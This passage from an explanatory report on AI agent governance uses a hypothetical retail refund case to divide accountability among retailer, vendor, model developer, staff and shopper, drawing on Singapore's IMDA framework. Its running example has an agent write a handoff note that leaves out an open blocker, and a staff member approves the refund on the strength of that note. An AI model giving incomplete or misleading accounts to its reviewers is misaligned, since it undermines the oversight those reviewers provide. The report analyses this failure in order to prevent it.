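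When a retailer and a vendor both run the agent, each should name an owner for it, because the person the retailer names can withdraw the agent's credential but can't edit its instructions. Neither owner should have to pay for the coat.

### How Singapore's framework divides the duties

IMDA wrote its voluntary framework mainly for organisations that deploy agents. Under the framework, these organisations and the people who oversee the agents are accountable for what the agents do. Version 1.5, from May 2026, distinguishes model developers, platform providers, system providers (which would include the coat agent's vendor), tool providers, deployers and end users. One company may have several of these roles.

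Within the deploying organisation, IMDA gives an example of how four groups might divide the work. The last column applies it to the retailer.

| Group | Main duties | In the coat case |
|---|---|---|
| Key decision makers | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and the escalation process | Management decides that an agent may issue refunds |
| Product teams | Define requirements, build, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it | Administrators set the €200 limit and the route to staff |
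| Cybersecurity teams | Set basic security rules and test the agent against attacks | The security team sets rules for the agent's credential |
| Users inside the organisation | Use the agent responsibly, attend training, report problems | Support staff report notes that seem misleading |

The retailer would still have to decide who is responsible for the ticketing screen. The product team would be the natural choice, but only if someone recognises that a ticketing system bought years earlier is now part of the agent's workflow.

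For outside companies, IMDA relies on contracts and the deployer's bargaining power. The deployer should clarify who has which obligations and ask the vendor for disclosures, separate identities for agents, and logs of tool calls. If the vendor can't provide these, the deployer should consider another product, build its own, or let the agent do less. End users, such as the shopper, should receive enough information to hold the organisation accountable and to understand any responsibilities of their own.

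In the framework, the consulting firm PwC describes how it divides duties for an agent that drafts internal reports. One owner is accountable for the responsible use of the application, a risk team advises on controls, a development team maintains the agent and watches for changes in the model, and subject specialists review each draft. The example combines a named owner with duties assigned according to what each party controls. But PwC does all of this itself, which is easier than dividing duties between a vendor and a retailer.

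In the first version of its framework, from January, IMDA advised tying each agent to a supervising human user or department that authorises its actions, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. A department is easier to name than a person, but then no one asks who in the department will act until something has gone wrong.

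### Other official guidance

The international guidance on agents from the May 2026 meeting in Singapore spreads responsibility more widely, across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. Its contributors conclude that none of them can make an agent safe alone. This is surely correct, but a retailer can't take a complaint to all of them. The EU's AI Act divides binding duties between provider and deployer, though mostly for high-risk systems.

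Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that data protection authorities in France, the United Kingdom and Spain have also published comments on agents. These authorities apply laws that already place most duties on the controller, which is the retailer in the coat example.

### Five questions for each action

A retailer can divide responsibility more precisely by asking, for each action that mattered, who granted the authority for it, who set the limits, who could foresee the harm, who could have stopped it, and who saw which information. The table lists the answers for the coat.

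| Question | The note to staff | The approval | The payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The retailer let the agent pass cases to staff | The retailer let staff approve amounts above €200 | The retailer let its order system instruct the payment company |
| Limits | The vendor decided what a note must contain | The administrators should have limited the approval to the amount | The administrators let the money go out with one blocker open |
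| Foresight | The vendor could expect some misleading notes | The retailer could expect busy staff to rely on notes | The retailer could expect losses if it paid without a scan |
| Power to stop | The vendor, by copying the blockers from the denial | The staff member, by declining or opening the order | The retailer, by having the order system check again |
| Information | The agent had both reasons for the denial | The staff member saw the note; whether she saw the scan status is unknown | The order system could read the scan status; the payment company couldn't |

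The retailer appears in every column and had the most reliable way to prevent the loss. The vendor is also responsible, but to a lesser degree. The model developer may have known in general terms that its models sometimes understate problems, but it had no control over the form of the note and never saw the case.

The retailer should fill in the table from records where it can and mark the remaining cells "unknown". Here, the cell that matters most for the staff member is unknown because the retailer failed to record her screen, so the retailer shouldn't hold the missing evidence against her.

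### Who must explain, repair, compensate and prevent

The party that can best explain a mistake often isn't the one that should pay for it, so the retailer should assign these duties separately.

| Party | Explain | Repair | Compensate | Prevent recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | What happened, to the shopper and its own management | Correct the order and trace the coat | Bear any loss that remains, unless its contract shifts part to the vendor | Block every refund while a blocker is open, and show blockers to staff |
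| Vendor | How the agent came to write the note | Search for similar notes in other cases | Pay what it promised in the contract | List every open blocker in each handoff |
| Model developer | Which model version ran, if the vendor asks | Nothing | Nothing without evidence of its own fault | Investigate if the vendor reports a pattern |
| Staff member | What she saw and why she approved | Nothing | Nothing | Report requests that are unclear |
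| Shopper | Whether and how she posted the coat | Send the coat or return the money, if she has both | Nothing more | Nothing |

The payment company only has to confirm the payment. Each duty to prevent a recurrence needs a named person and a date. The person at the retailer who owns the agent should check both the retailer's changes and the vendor's, for example by sending a test case with a missing scan through the whole process.

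The staff member should be able to explain her decision without fear of punishment. If she expects to lose her job, she has a strong reason to claim she checked the order, and the retailer may never find out that the screen hid the scan status.

### When approval transfers responsibility

An approval transfers responsibility for a decision if the approver has the authority to make it, the information and skill to judge it, enough time, and a real option to refuse. If the staff member had the time and the freedom to say no, she became responsible for deciding that €480 was an acceptable amount. Her authority didn't cover the scan requirement, so her approval couldn't transfer responsibility for ignoring it. Anyone who misinforms an approver also remains responsible for that, despite the approval.

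The details could change this. If the screen clearly showed that there was no scan and she knew that only the warehouse could resolve it, she shares responsibility for the payment even though she had no right to waive the rule. If she noticed the problem but her manager demanded 60 decisions an hour and criticised anyone who declined, Thompson's question about which options a person really had applies, and much of her share moves to the manager.

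Approval is a mere formality when the reviewer almost never has a chance to change the result. Hvizdalova suspects that people are rubber-stamping when they approve 99% of an agent's proposals. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take, but treats low figures only as possible warning signs.

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is catching errors. Suppose staff receive 1,000 refund requests, 10 of them wrong. A perfect reviewer, who rejects only those 10, has the same 99% approval rate as one who rejects 10 at random and probably lets all or nearly all of the wrong ones through. The retailer can tell the two apart only by checking their decisions against cases where it knows the right answer.

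For expensive or irreversible actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers could be required to write a justification before they decide. In the coat case, the staff member should have to state her evidence. If her only evidence is the agent's note, the request should go back until someone has checked the order.
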